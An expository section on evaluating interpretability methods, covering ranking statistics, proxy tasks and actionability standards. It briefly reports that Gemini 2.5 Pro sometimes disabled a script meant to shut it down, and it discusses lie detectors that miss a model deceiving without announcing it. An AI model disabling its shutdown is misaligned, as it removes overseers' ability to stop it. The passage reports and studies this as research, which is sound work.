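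Five methods can rank in only 120 orders, and 42 of these have a correlation of at least 0.6 or at most −0.6 with a given ranking. If synthetic and real performance were unrelated, a correlation this strong would therefore occur 35% of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.35). With five methods, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.6 becomes significant with about 12 methods, more than many comparisons of explanation methods include.

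A weak correlation is also hard to interpret if the methods perform about equally well, because small errors can then change their order. Karim shows that a ranking is certain to transfer if each method's benchmark score differs from its real score by less than half the smallest gap between the methods' real scores. If two methods have real error rates of 10% and 12%, for example, each benchmark score must be less than 1 percentage point off. With only a few methods, it is more informative to report each score on real data with its margin of error, and to check whether the winner of the synthetic test still beats a simple baseline.

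### Proxy tasks tied to a real goal

All these procedures assume that the score measures something useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed starting from a real goal and choosing a proxy task where success would make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to that goal. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and developing a complicated method only if these fail.

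The team based this advice partly on its own work with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where a linear probe did better than the autoencoders.

In another case, the team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to analyse its activations.

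Simple baselines also do better in other comparisons. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark AxBench, on which prompting and finetuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Comparing interpretability methods only with one another would not show this.

The main objection is that a proxy becomes a worse measure of its goal once researchers optimise for it. Suppose they want to detect lies, and their proxy task consists of cases in which a model writes that it is about to lie. A detector that looks for such admissions will score well but miss a model that deceives without announcing it. The DeepMind team acknowledges this danger and says researchers should regularly look for ways in which the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it no longer measures progress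 towards the goal. Critics answer that this doesn't explain how to tell when a proxy needs replacing.

Testing a method on a second test that nobody optimises for can partly show whether it is valid. For example, the gains from Hase and Potts's training on planted hints did not carry over to more general questions, so the training had not improved faithfulness in general. CHIVE served as a similar second test for tools that had done well in auditing games. This check works only if the second test is closer to the goal than the first, which researchers have to judge without a score.

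### Judging a method by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues also propose judging interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings guide actions that serve some purpose other than interpretability itself. They assess this by how precisely the work specifies an action (concreteness) and how much evidence there is that the action helps (validation).

For example, a paper might report that heat maps of an X-ray model highlight a hospital tag, and add that this "could inform safety research". It would score low on both concreteness and validation. A recommendation to crop the tag out of the images and retrain the model would be more concrete. If the researchers also did this and showed that the new model was more accurate at other hospitals, the paper would score high on validation too. Orgad and colleagues give a real example from robotics, in which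 researchers estimated which demonstrations had harmed a robot's training and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

Orgad and colleagues want different evidence depending on how a method is used. They want an intervention that changes a model to beat standard alternatives, work in other models and settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. For an explanation meant to help users, they want experiments that measure users' decisions, speed or reliance on the model. They also ask whether users understand the explanation and whether it is stable when the input changes slightly.

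Orgad and colleagues propose actionability as a common standard but do not require every paper to meet it. Some researchers object that demanding immediate applications would discourage valuable work, because nobody can predict which basic discoveries will become useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research is necessary, and note that early studies of how language models store facts later led to methods for editing those facts. Even at their 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

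A more serious weakness is that a useful action does not prove the explanation behind it was correct. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour, but this depends on what the result is compared with. Cropping the X-rays might improve the model even if the model never used the tag, perhaps because the crop also removed other distracting marks. The researchers could test this by cropping an equally large area that the heat map did not highlight and retraining the model on those images. If the second model improved just as much, the gain could not be attributed to the heat map.
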